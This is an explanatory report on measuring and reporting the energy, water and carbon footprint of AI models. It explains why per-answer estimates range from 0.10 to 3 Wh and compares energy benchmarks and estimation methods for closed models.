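# Open reference datasets and standard reporting for the environmental footprint of AI

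## What a footprint figure counts and why published figures disagree

The environmental footprint of an AI system is the electricity and water used to build and run it, plus the resulting greenhouse gas emissions. AI companies publish few figures on these, so outside researchers measure the systems they can access and estimate the rest. Their results are hard to compare, so since 2019 researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed common tests, open collections of published figures, and standard forms for reporting new ones.

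The best-known disagreement is over the electricity used for one chatbot answer, where published figures range thirtyfold, from 0.10 to about 3 watt-hours (Wh). De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, gave an early estimate of about 3 Wh for a request to ChatGPT. A 2025 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, estimated roughly 0.3 Wh. In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for an average query in *The Gentle Singularity*, but did not explain how OpenAI had calculated it. Two months later, Google published its own measurements in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant, and 0.10 Wh for the same assistant in the same month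 under a narrower way of counting.

### The quantities involved

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. The energy used for one answer would keep a 10-watt LED bulb lit for eighteen minutes if the answer took 3 Wh, or about a minute and a half if it took 0.24 Wh. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill, and a million make a megawatt-hour (MWh).

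AI models use electricity at two stages, training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. At both stages, most of the computation happens in accelerators, specialised chips such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. For years researchers looked mainly at training, but inference for a popular service can soon use more electricity. De Vries cites an estimate of 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, and an analyst firm's figures implying that ChatGPT used 564 MWh a day in early 2023. On those figures, three days of answering requests used more electricity than training GPT-3.

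Accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and memory that also draw power, and the building around them needs electricity for cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the building's share by dividing a data centre's total electricity use by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means the building adds 20% to the equipment's electricity use. Google's data centres average 1.09. PUE does not measure what the equipment does with its electricity. In *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*, Jhaveri and Palat (2025) compare this to knowing how much fuel reaches a car's engine but not how far the car goes.

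Analysts convert electricity use to emissions by multiplying it by carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, measured in grams of CO2 equivalent. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives 820 grams for coal and 24 for hydropower. An answer that takes 0.24 Wh therefore emits about 0.2 grams on pure coal power and about 0.006 grams on pure hydropower, even on the same machine. Making, transporting and disposing of the hardware causes further emissions, called embodied emissions, which are spread over the hardware's use.

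Water use is similarly split into direct and indirect. Direct use is the water that a data centre evaporates to cool its machines, and indirect use is the water that power stations consume to generate its electricity. Elsworth and colleagues count only cooling water and get 0.26 millilitres per Gemini prompt. They set this beside the 45 millilitres that the French developer Mistral AI reported for a typical answer from its own assistant. Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which follows a product from raw materials to disposal. The two figures measure different things, so neither study supports the conclusion that Gemini uses about 170 times less water.

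### Where the spread comes from

Arithmetic errors explain very little of the disagreement. De Vries's estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT request, for example, follows correctly from its inputs. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers. At 6.5 kilowatts each, these would use 564 MWh a day, or 2.9 Wh for each of 195 million daily requests. De Vries wrote "at most" because the calculation assumes that every server runs at full power around the clock. A second calculation in the same article is weaker. Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model would likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search, and de Vries multiplied this by 0.3 Wh, a 2009 figure for a Google search. This converts a remark about money into a quantity of electricity, so its agreement with the server-based estimate adds little support. Elsworth and colleagues do make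 a slip, giving the water use of their narrow count as 0.12 millilitres in a table and 0.15 in the text, but errors of that size can't explain a tenfold difference between energy estimates, such as 0.3 and 3 Wh.

The functional unit, the unit of work to which a figure refers, matters much more. Many figures are given per query, but queries vary in how much work they require. Language models produce text in tokens, fragments of about three-quarters of a word, and each token takes roughly the same computation. The estimate behind de Vries's figure assumed 2,000 tokens of output per request, while Epoch AI assumed 500 and considered even that generous. This difference alone changes the result by a factor of about four. Energy use also depends on the length of the input. Epoch AI estimates that a query with a long magazine article attached uses around 2.5 Wh, and one with 200 pages attached almost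 40 Wh.

The model and its hardware also changed between 2023 and 2025. SemiAnalysis assumed a model with 175 billion parameters on an older Nvidia chip, while Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters on a newer, more efficient chip. The tenfold gap between the two estimates therefore comes mostly from comparing a long answer on an old system with a medium-length answer on a newer one.

Published figures also differ in their measurement boundary, meaning what they count. Google's 0.24 Wh consists of 0.14 Wh for the accelerators, 0.06 for the servers' other processors and memory, 0.02 for machines kept idle in reserve, and 0.02 for the building. Counting only the accelerators would give 0.14 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues' narrow figure is lower still, at 0.10 Wh, because they also included only the most efficient tenth of data centres, to imitate a test on fully loaded machines. The narrower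 boundary reduces the figure by a factor of about 1.7 and the choice of data centres by a further factor of about 1.4, for a total factor of 2.4.

How heavily the operator loads the machines can matter more than the boundary. A server that handles many requests together (batching) spreads its power over all of them. Elsworth and colleagues point to two test programmes that measured the same freely available model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and got about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the boundary, the test conditions or both.

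A newer figure can also cover more than an earlier one. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from Epoch AI, gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. That is twice Epoch AI's figure from the year before, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

| Source | Wh per answer | Unit of work | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries | at most 2.9 | ChatGPT request, early 2023 | whole servers at full power, no building overhead |
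| Epoch AI | about 0.3 | ChatGPT query with 500 tokens of output | servers and building overhead |
| Altman | 0.34 | "average" ChatGPT query | not stated |
| Elsworth and colleagues, broad count | 0.24 | median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | accelerators, rest of server, idle machines, building overhead |
| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow count | 0.10 | Gemini text prompt, most efficient sites | accelerators only |
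| Ostrovsky | about 0.6 | 100-word message to a free chatbot | running the model plus a share of its development |

Differences in model size and kind of service explain more of the gap between published figures than differences in boundary do. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, an open database of such estimates, adjusted 33 figures for a short chat answer to one boundary and still found a hundredfold spread, but the five that describe a mainstream assistant or a comparable large service lie within a factor of 1.8. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because three of the five are estimates built on assumptions and a fourth is Altman's unexplained number.

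The old figure still circulates without its qualifications. A New York University photo caption gives 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request, citing the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research body. The caption omits both the "at most" and the early 2023 server count behind the figure.

### Benchmarks, reference datasets and reporting formats

The proposed remedies do different jobs, and people who argue for "standardisation" often run them together.

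A benchmark is a fixed test that puts different models through the same tasks on the same hardware. AI Energy Score, for example, runs models on one type of Nvidia accelerator and converts their energy use into a star rating. The results can help people choose between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and researchers can repeat the test. Closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the provider's service, can't be tested this way unless the provider cooperates. AI Energy Score also handles requests one at a time, which keeps the comparison fair but, as Elsworth and colleagues at Google argue, probably overstates the energy per answer in commercial service. Google has an interest in making that argument, but the technical point about batching, or processing requests together, holds regardless.

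A reference dataset is a collection of published figures, released in numbered versions with the source and method of each figure. Its editors take no new measurements. A researcher can use it to see that 0.10 and 0.24 describe the same Google service, and an analyst modelling future demand can work from a range instead of the number most recently quoted in newspapers. However, the dataset is only as good as the figures others have published, and its entries are not audited facts. Bahi warns against using TokWatt to rank commercial products or to comply with regulations.

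A reporting format is a list of fields that must accompany a figure: the unit of work, the equipment counted, the period and the source of the carbon factor. If OpenAI had filled one in, Altman's 0.34 Wh would be usable. Regulators and large buyers have the most to gain, because they can demand a completed form from a supplier whose machines they will never see. Jhaveri and Palat want United States agencies to draft a common template, test it in a voluntary programme and then have Congress make reporting compulsory, perhaps for data centres with more than 10 megawatts of computing equipment. The data would inform official energy outlooks and grid planning. But a format cannot make anyone report, and a complete form can still contain a wrong number.

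Grid planners get the least from benchmarks. They need to know how many megawatts of demand will be added at each substation and in what year, and they can infer almost none of that from a downloadable model's energy use per answer. The useful part for them is mandatory reporting by site.

### Calls for reporting since 2019

Researchers were complaining about missing figures before ChatGPT. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, trained several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power draw, and scaled it up to the training times that the models' developers had reported. They multiplied the result by a PUE of 1.58, then the world average, and by the average carbon intensity of the United States grid. Training one large translation model came to about 87 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. An automated search for a better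 design of that model came to about 284 tonnes, five times the lifetime emissions of a car. Quoting the larger number as the footprint of "training a model" changes the functional unit. They asked researchers to report training time and computing resources. In the same year Lottick, Susai and colleagues (2019), in *Energy Usage Reports*, offered software that writes such a report automatically. Henderson and colleagues followed with a fuller scheme that included a tracking tool, standard appendices for papers, and a leaderboard for energy-efficient algorithms. They also checked 100 papers drawn at random from the 2019 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 46 named their hardware, 45 gave a running time, one measured energy and none gave carbon.

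*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) also suggested green badges at conferences and compulsory reporting for submitted papers. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google, recommended in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that papers state their emissions. Tracking tools and leaderboards have caught on, and AI Energy Score is a leaderboard that uses tracking software, but reporting has not become a habit. Castaño (2023), in *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, studied the main public library of open models and found that the share reporting emissions had stalled. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, report that transparency declined as models grew and that rough estimates quoted out of context filled the gap. Google's 2025 paper is more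 transparent, but it leaves out training, where the discussion began. As late as September 2026, *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) describes transparency as a low priority for many AI companies.

### Whether per-answer figures matter

Some critics regard the argument over whether an answer uses 0.3 or 3 Wh as a distraction, because the effect on grids and the climate depends on total demand. A small figure per answer can make a fast-growing total sound harmless. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* made this objection to Altman's figure, which left out how many more requests each person may now be making.

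A rough calculation strengthens their case. ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion prompts a day by July 2025, according to Live Science's *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?* At 0.34 Wh each, that is an average draw of about 35 megawatts. Ostrovsky puts the power use of all AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, at least several hundred times as much. The dates differ and ChatGPT is only one service, but these differences can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Most of the electricity must go to uses other than short chat answers, such as training, experiments and heavier kinds of use.

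Total energy use can rise even as energy per answer falls. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, while Ostrovsky says data-centre power requirements have been roughly doubling annually. De Vries had warned of this rebound effect, in which efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. The same article forecasts demand from server shipments, without any per-answer figure. If Nvidia ships 1.5 million AI servers in 2027, they could use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours a year at full power (a terawatt-hour is a million MWh).

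The critics are right about planning, but per-use figures are still useful for other decisions. A public agency can't use a count of chips to choose which of two models to buy, and a developer can't use one to check whether a software change saved anything. Per-use figures also help people who feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. Forecasters need detail as well. Energy analyst Koomey (2024) argues in *Our new article in Joule*, which introduces a piece on data needs, that without better data they will fall back on shortcuts that are more uncertain and explain less.

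The per-answer figure is becoming less meaningful for agents, AI systems that carry out a task through many steps of their own. Jhaveri and Palat expected in 2025 that energy per query would no longer give the full picture for such work. In Bahi's database, one task delegated to a coding agent uses about 150 Wh, as much as about 440 short chat answers, but the 150 Wh figure comes from a single source.

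## Measuring electricity in service and on a test bench

A company that runs an AI service can meter the electricity its machines use to serve its users. This measurement reflects real traffic and a real data centre, but only the operator can take it. Outsiders have to load a model onto a test machine, send it a fixed set of requests and meter the electricity the machine uses. Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat this bench test, though the conditions may be very different from those in a commercial data centre.

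### Metering a live service

Google's study of its Gemini assistant is the most detailed published measurement in service. Elsworth and colleagues began by listing every model that helps to answer Gemini prompts, including the supporting models that classify a prompt or route it elsewhere. Google's internal records showed which machines ran each model and for how long. Each machine consists of one or more trays of accelerators connected to a host tray, which holds ordinary processors and memory. The team read the power of all these trays at their power supplies, so the measurement includes more than the chips. They then calculated, for each model:

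energy per prompt = (machine power × time allocated × PUE, summed over all machines) ÷ prompts answered

The allocated time includes periods when a machine is idle. Google keeps spare machines switched on for traffic spikes and breakdowns, and the formula spreads their energy over the prompts. The team measured over at least a day, so prompts in progress at the start or end made no noticeable difference.

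Accelerators account for 58% of the resulting 0.24 Wh and idle machines for 10%. Google keeps the idle share low by moving models between machines as demand changes. An operator with a few servers and little demand at night would probably have a larger idle share.

The formula gives one average energy per prompt for each model, so the study has no reading for any individual prompt. To get a figure for the whole assistant, the team ranked the models by that average, counted their text prompts starting from the lowest until they reached half of the total, and reported the average of the model at that point as the energy of the "median prompt". Elsworth and colleagues preferred this to a mean because a small share of prompts, those with very long text or those sent to little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and that share varies a lot over time.

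The median of 0.24 Wh is a reasonable way to describe typical use, but multiplying it by the number of Gemini prompts doesn't give Gemini's total electricity use. That calculation requires the mean, which is almost certainly higher because the distribution is skewed in the way the paper describes. Google could easily have published the mean, since it is total energy divided by total prompts. The paper also doesn't give the length of the median prompt or its answer, so nobody can convert the figure to energy per token.

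The narrower figure of 0.10 Wh covers only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. For the same sites, the paper also lists 0.04 Wh for other processors and memory, 0.02 Wh for idle machines and 0.01 Wh for the building. The total under the full boundary is therefore about 0.17 Wh, roughly 30% below the fleet average. The energy one company uses to serve one product can thus differ by that much from site to site, mostly because some sites keep their machines busier.

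Elsworth and colleagues attribute the 33-fold fall in energy between May 2024 and May 2025 to a 23-fold gain from changes to the models and a 1.4-fold gain from busier machines. The fall implies that the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 Wh, well above the 3 Wh estimate that Google's paper treats as outdated. Because the reported figure is a median, it drops at once if Google moves typical prompts from a large model to a small one, even if neither model has become more efficient. The paper lists smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the causes of the improvement, so some of the 23-fold gain probably comes from moving prompts to them. The 33-fold fall is therefore a poor guide to how much any particular model will improve in a year.

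Outside readers have mostly welcomed the study. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, praised it for metering a production service, whereas earlier publications relied on theory or small test systems. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) noted that the study excludes image and video generation. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, credit it with the most comprehensive scope of any such measurement, but object that results from Google's internal systems don't generalise well. Google designs its own accelerators and much of the software that runs on them, so its figure is of little use for estimating the energy use of a rival on Nvidia hardware.

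### What the test benches hold fixed

AI Energy Score, led by researchers at Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce, aims to give AI models something like the energy label on a refrigerator. It started in February 2025 with 166 models, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). Its documentation lists ten tasks, including text generation, summarisation, speech recognition and image generation. Each task has 1,000 queries, drawn equally from three existing datasets. The project runs every model through the queries ten times on Nvidia H100 accelerators and reports the average accelerator energy in watt-hours per 1,000 queries.

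Text-generation models fall into three classes by size. Class A models, with up to 20 billion parameters, would fit on a single consumer graphics card. Class B models, with up to 66 billion, need one data-centre accelerator, and Class C models need several. Each model receives one to five stars relative to others in its class. The text-generation queries are an odd mixture for a chatbot test, because only one of their three sources, UltraChat, consists of conversations. The other two, WikiText and OSCAR, contain encyclopedia and web text.

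A group at the University of Michigan runs the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, which tries to reproduce a busy commercial service. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, describe the method. They use the same kind of serving software as commercial operators, load it with realistic requests and wait until the server is handling as many at once as its settings allow. They count only the energy used in this steady state, because a server that is filling up or emptying spreads its power over fewer requests. Then:

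energy per answer = (steady-state energy ÷ steady-state tokens) × average tokens per answer

Chung and colleagues (2026) measured 0.151 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in ordinary conversation. Answers averaged 627 tokens, so an average answer used about 95 joules, or 0.026 Wh (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules).

Reporting energy per answer accounts for differences in answer length, which a per-token figure leaves out. Given the same prompts, Mistral Large wrote answers 36% longer on average than Mixtral 8×7B, another model from the same developer. Two models that use the same energy per token can therefore use noticeably different amounts per answer.

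Version 3.0, released on 4 February 2026, includes reasoning tasks and newer models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT OSS (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, *Release*, 2026). The accompanying study covers 46 models and seven tasks in 1,858 configurations on the H100 and its successor, the B200. The software and leaderboard are open to everyone (University of Michigan, *AI energy use*, 2026), and since March 2026 researchers have been able to load the measurements directly into their own programs.

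MLPerf Power is part of MLPerf, a family of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Participants, mostly hardware makers and cloud companies, test their own systems and can choose to submit power measurements with their speed results. *MLPerf Power* (2024) presents the benchmark as a standard for machines of every size, from devices drawing microwatts to installations drawing megawatts.

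| | Hardware | Requests handled together | Equipment metered | Answer length | Who can submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Google's fleet | as many as real traffic brings | accelerators, rest of server, idle machines, building | as in real use, not published | Google only |
| AI Energy Score | H100 | one | accelerators for the score, with processors and memory recorded separately | counted per query, whatever the length | anyone for open-weight models, the developer for closed ones |
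| ML.ENERGY | H100 and B200 | many settings, up to the memory limit | accelerators | each model's own average for the task | anyone can run the software on open-weight models |
| *MLPerf Power* | the submitter's choice | the submitter's choice, within the test's rules | whole system | set by the test | organisations with physical access to the machine |

### Accelerators alone or the whole server

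AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY both base their headline figures on accelerators alone, for decent reasons. Accelerators take 50–70% of the power in a data centre, according to Chung and colleagues, and the same model of chip behaves similarly in any server, whereas processors and memory vary from one server to the next. Researchers can also use software to read an accelerator's energy use on a rented machine, without physical access to it. But the accelerator's energy use is well below the total energy needed to produce an answer.

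Take an invented example. A public agency runs a chatbot on its own server, which gives 1,000 answers in six minutes. During that time the accelerators use 200 Wh and the rest of the server uses 90 Wh, in a building with a PUE of 1.2. The full count is:

(200 + 90) × 1.2 = 348 Wh per 1,000 answers, or 0.348 Wh each

Counting only the accelerator's electricity gives 0.20 Wh for the same answers, which omits 0.09 Wh used by the rest of the server and 0.058 Wh used by the building. The total of 0.348 Wh still excludes electricity used while the server is idle. If the invented agency keeps its server on all night, it should spread that electricity over the day's answers too, as Google does.

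AI Energy Score's documentation also recommends calculating a total by adding the electricity used by the processors, memory, networking and storage, then multiplying by the PUE. Elsworth and colleagues report that the project suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server and assuming a PUE of 1.2. For the invented agency, this gives 0.312 Wh, which is about 10% too low but much closer than the unadjusted figure.

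MLPerf Power avoids the problem by metering the whole machine with a power analyser, so only people with the physical access to install one can take part. The measurement also usually excludes energy used outside the server. Firmus, a company that cools its servers in liquid, submitted training results measured at the power shelves of its racks, and MLCommons and other members checked them. Firmus acknowledges that these measurements are incomplete because the data centre around the servers also uses energy.

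MLPerf Power's main weakness is that few organisations use it. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the September 2025 round of MLPerf's inference tests drew two power submissions, one from Lenovo for a data-centre system and one from GATEOverflow for a smaller device. Chung and colleagues add that MLPerf Power covers only a few models for each task, sometimes just one. It can help a buyer compare two servers, but it's little use for choosing between models.

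### Batching and utilisation

Test benches differ most in how many requests they have a machine process at once. An accelerator must read the model's parameters from memory for each step of text it generates, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. The chip also draws some power even when it has little work. In the 2026 study by Chung and colleagues, larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five before the gain levelled off.

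Larger batches make users wait longer, though often not by much. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a chatbot operator that accepts 77 milliseconds per token, which is still faster than most people read, would use 44% less energy than one running the model as fast as possible. Memory also limits batch size, because each request in a batch needs its own space. With the larger GPT OSS model, one H100 could handle only 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%, even though twice as many chips were running.

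AI Energy Score's fixed batch of one request distorts comparisons between models because it raises some results by a larger factor than others. Chung and colleagues tested two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini and the nearly twice as large Phi-3 Small. As the batches grew, the larger model came to use less energy per answer than the smaller one, because it needs less memory for each request and so can process more requests at once.

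The 2026 study found a similar reversal when it compared models that store their numbers in 8 bits with 16-bit versions. At batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, with a median increase of 30%. At batches of 65 to 256, they used less in 11 of 12, with a median saving of 11%. Someone who chose between these versions using small-batch bench tests could easily pick the one that uses more energy in a busy service.

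A batch of one does suit some users, such as a person running a model on a desktop computer. Chung and colleagues say that none of the rival benchmarks is fundamentally wrong, since each serves a different purpose. Their own benchmark, ML.ENERGY, has the opposite bias because it measures a server that is always full, whereas real services have quiet hours. The headline comparisons in the 2026 study also use whichever configuration consumed the least energy. As a rough indication of the effect, the accelerators in Google's average data centre used 1.4 times as much energy per prompt as those in its most efficient tenth. For a commercial chatbot, then, ML.ENERGY's figures are probably somewhat low and AI Energy Score's far too high.

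### Reasoning models: 30 times or 100 times

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it hard to give a per-answer figure for them. In December 2025, Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's *AI Energy Score v2* added reasoning to the project's tests. The press then reported two different results from the study. Bloomberg Law's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (4 December 2025) said that reasoning models used 100 times more energy on average than models without reasoning or with it switched off. The Star (2025) reprinted the article in full. Metz and Bass (2025) gave the figure as 30 times in the version that Fortune ran on 5 December.

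The two full versions differ in one other number. A slimmed-down version of DeepSeek R1 used 50 Wh for 1,000 prompts with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it used 308,186 Wh according to The Star and 7,626 Wh according to Metz and Bass. The figures for the other models are identical.

The lower figure, thirty times, is the one to use because the project's own data support it. The December 2025 AI Energy Score leaderboard lists its highest entry as 342,822 times its lowest, which is 0.06 Wh per 1,000 queries. That puts the highest entry near 20,000 Wh, so a result of 308,186 Wh would be about fifteen times too large. The correction to this one model could also explain the change in the average. The study covered 40 models, so removing 300,000 Wh from the total lowers the average by at least 7,500 Wh, about as much as the corrected DeepSeek model used in its entire test.

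The headline 30-fold increase still can't be applied to a particular model. The leaderboard lists five small models with reasoning on and off, and their increases range from 46-fold for Qwen3-0.6B to nearly 700-fold for SmolLM3-3B. All five are well above 30, so the headline figure must mainly reflect a comparison between groups of models, with larger models lowering it. OpenAI's largest GPT OSS model used only 1.6 times as much energy on its "high" reasoning setting as on "low", but both settings involve some reasoning.

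The large ratios also depend on very short answers with reasoning off. In that mode, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 18 Wh per 1,000 queries, or about 66 joules each. An H100 running at its limit of 700 watts uses that much in a tenth of a second, so the model can't have written more than a few words. Part of the 514-fold increase for this model comes from comparing a few words with a full answer. In ordinary use, a chatbot with reasoning off writes several paragraphs.

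The 2026 study by Chung and colleagues gives a better idea of how much reasoning increases energy use in a busy service. On average, solving a problem with reasoning used 1.28 Wh, 25 times as much as an ordinary chat answer without reasoning (0.05 Wh). Length explains most of the difference, because the reasoning answers averaged 6,988 tokens and the chat answers 717. Longer answers also take up more memory, so fewer fit into a batch and each token uses more energy. Qwen 3 32B, tested in both modes, showed a 23-fold increase. The reasoning prompts were also harder than the chat prompts, so the ratio combines the effects of reasoning and question difficulty. AI Energy Score used the same prompts throughout, so it isolates the effect of reasoning better.

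The absolute figures from the two benches are much further apart. SmolLM3-3B, with 3 billion parameters, used 12.8 Wh per reasoning answer in AI Energy Score. Qwen 3 32B, about ten times its size, used 0.61 Wh in ML.ENERGY. The chips, prompts and batch sizes all differed, so these figures don't show that the larger model is 21 times more efficient.

### Ageing hardware

Bench results go out of date as operators replace their chips. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 and H100 chips running language models at equal response speed, and the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons. The median saving was 35%, but individual results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more, so an H100 result can't be converted into a B200 result with a single factor. AI Energy Score keeps using the H100 so that old and new results stay comparable, but this becomes harder to justify as services adopt newer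 chips. By September 2026, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* was reporting results for Vera Rubin, the generation after the B200.

The size of the test machine can matter even more than its age. *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (Hugging Face, August 2025) reported that Microsoft's Phi-4 used 4.03 Wh for a 25-token answer on a machine with eight older A100 accelerators. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, the same model used 28.74 Wh for 1,000 queries, or 0.029 Wh each, about 140 times less. Phi-4 fits on a single accelerator, so the higher figure most likely included a lot of nearly idle equipment. Both figures come from Hugging Face and relied on the measuring software CodeCarbon, and a newspaper could report either as "the energy use of Phi-4".

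The ML.ENERGY Newsletter warned in March 2026 that measurements of accelerator energy can be inaccurate when a test is very short or when trials run without a break between them.

### Ratings, answer quality and closed models

AI Energy Score's stars make its results easy to use, but they can hide large differences in energy use between models. The project divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands, so one model with very high energy use can leave nearly all the others in the top band. In text classification, 10 of the 13 models on the December 2025 leaderboard have five stars. In question answering, the five-star models range from 0.06 to 34 Wh per 1,000 queries, a more than 500-fold difference.

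The stars weren't consistent with each other either. According to AI Energy Score's documentation, they are recalculated at every update, but on the December 2025 leaderboard phi-4 has one star at 28.74 Wh, while gemma-3-4b, in the same class, uses more energy (34.39 Wh) and has four. The pattern fits two separate scales, one for the models tested in February and another for those tested in December, when a model using 81.82 Wh widened the range. Buyers are better off comparing watt-hours and ignoring the stars.

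The star ratings and watt-hour figures don't account for the quality of a model's answers. The model with the lowest energy use in text generation, distilgpt2, has five stars, although it dates from 2019 and can barely stay on topic. The documentation advises users to weigh accuracy and speed alongside energy, but doesn't provide those figures. A weak model that needs three attempts may use more electricity than a better one that succeeds the first time, and a test that measures energy per query can't detect this. Energy per correctly completed task would be a more useful measure for buyers, though someone would have to define "correctly" for each task.

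The most widely used assistants are missing. AI Energy Score lets developers of closed models run the test privately in a sealed software package on their own H100s, then upload the log files and attest that they are accurate. At the launch, Hugging Face said it particularly wanted to test proprietary models with millions of daily users, but ten months later all 40 models in the reasoning study were freely available.

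## Estimating models that outsiders cannot measure

Outsiders cannot measure the energy use of closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they have to calculate it. They usually multiply the power of the hardware by the time an answer occupies it, then divide by the number of answers in progress at once. Companies rarely reveal any of these quantities. Outsiders can only see how quickly the text arrives, its price, and how open-weight models behave in tests.

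### Counting operations

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT answer starts from the arithmetic inside the model. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.) Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had 100 billion active parameters, so an answer of 500 tokens needs about 100 trillion operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion a second, but Epoch AI assumed that chips in service reach only 10% of that speed. The answer then occupies one chip for about a second. With its share of the server and the building, an H100 draws up to 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed 70% of this on average:

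1 second × 1,500 watts × 0.7 = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh

The energy estimate assumes that chips reach 10% of their peak speed, and it would double if they reached only 5%. Epoch AI checked this guess against the prices that hosting companies charge for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of known size. Generating a million tokens would cost 22 cents on H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at full speed. The average price was $3.50, which implies that the chips reach about 6% of their peak if the hosts make no profit, and more if they do. This check uses the chip's peak for 8-bit numbers, which is about twice the 16-bit peak in the energy estimate, so the result corresponds to nearly 13% of the 16-bit peak and supports the 10% guess fairly well.

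The size of the model is harder to check. Epoch AI believed that GPT-4o had between 100 and 400 billion total parameters, and used the top of that range to avoid understating the energy. Boettiger, modelling a typical large commercial model, assumes 300 billion active parameters, three times the 100 billion that Epoch AI assumed were active. Under other assumptions that Epoch AI considers possible, its estimate ranges from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

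### Borrowing speeds from open models

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, skip the count of operations and start from the speed of real servers. The team, all Microsoft employees, took speeds that Nvidia had published for large open-weight models on fully loaded H100 servers and calculated:

energy per answer = server power × PUE × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second

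The tokens per second cover all the requests a server handles together, so the formula already accounts for batching. To reflect the uncertainty in the other terms, the team ran the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn values. Server power centred on 70% of the maximum, PUE mostly fell between 1.05 and 1.40, and the median answer had 300 tokens. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median result was 0.31 Wh, and half lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Answers with a median of 5,000 tokens, as a reasoning model might write, took 3.91 Wh.

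This method assumes that closed models run about as fast as these open ones and that the servers are always busy, so the median of 0.31 Wh leaves out idle machines. When Oviedo and colleagues calculate the demand of a whole service, they add 31% for quiet hours, spare capacity and networking. They arrive at 0.73 gigawatt-hours a day for a billion ordinary answers, or 0.73 Wh per answer, which is the figure to use for a service's total demand. It is more than twice the median, mainly because a few heavy answers pull up the mean, as with Gemini.

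The paper also concludes that estimates based on lightly loaded machines overstate energy per answer by a factor of 4 to 20. Microsoft sells AI computing and has a commercial interest in this result, but the bench tests of batching are consistent with it. The conclusion applies to large services, though. In its *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool*, data-centre research group Uptime Intelligence (2026) notes that systems run by ordinary companies may have uneven demand and long idle periods. Assuming a full server underestimates energy per answer for those systems.

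### Inferring energy from response time

In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimate the energy use of closed models from how fast the service responds, which outsiders can observe. They add the wait for the first token to the time taken to generate the rest, then multiply the total by the power of the assumed hardware and by PUE. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.42 Wh for an answer of 300 tokens, and 1.79 Wh for a prompt of 10,000 tokens with an answer of 1,500. The estimate for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is 39 Wh for the longer task, with a standard deviation of 20 Wh.

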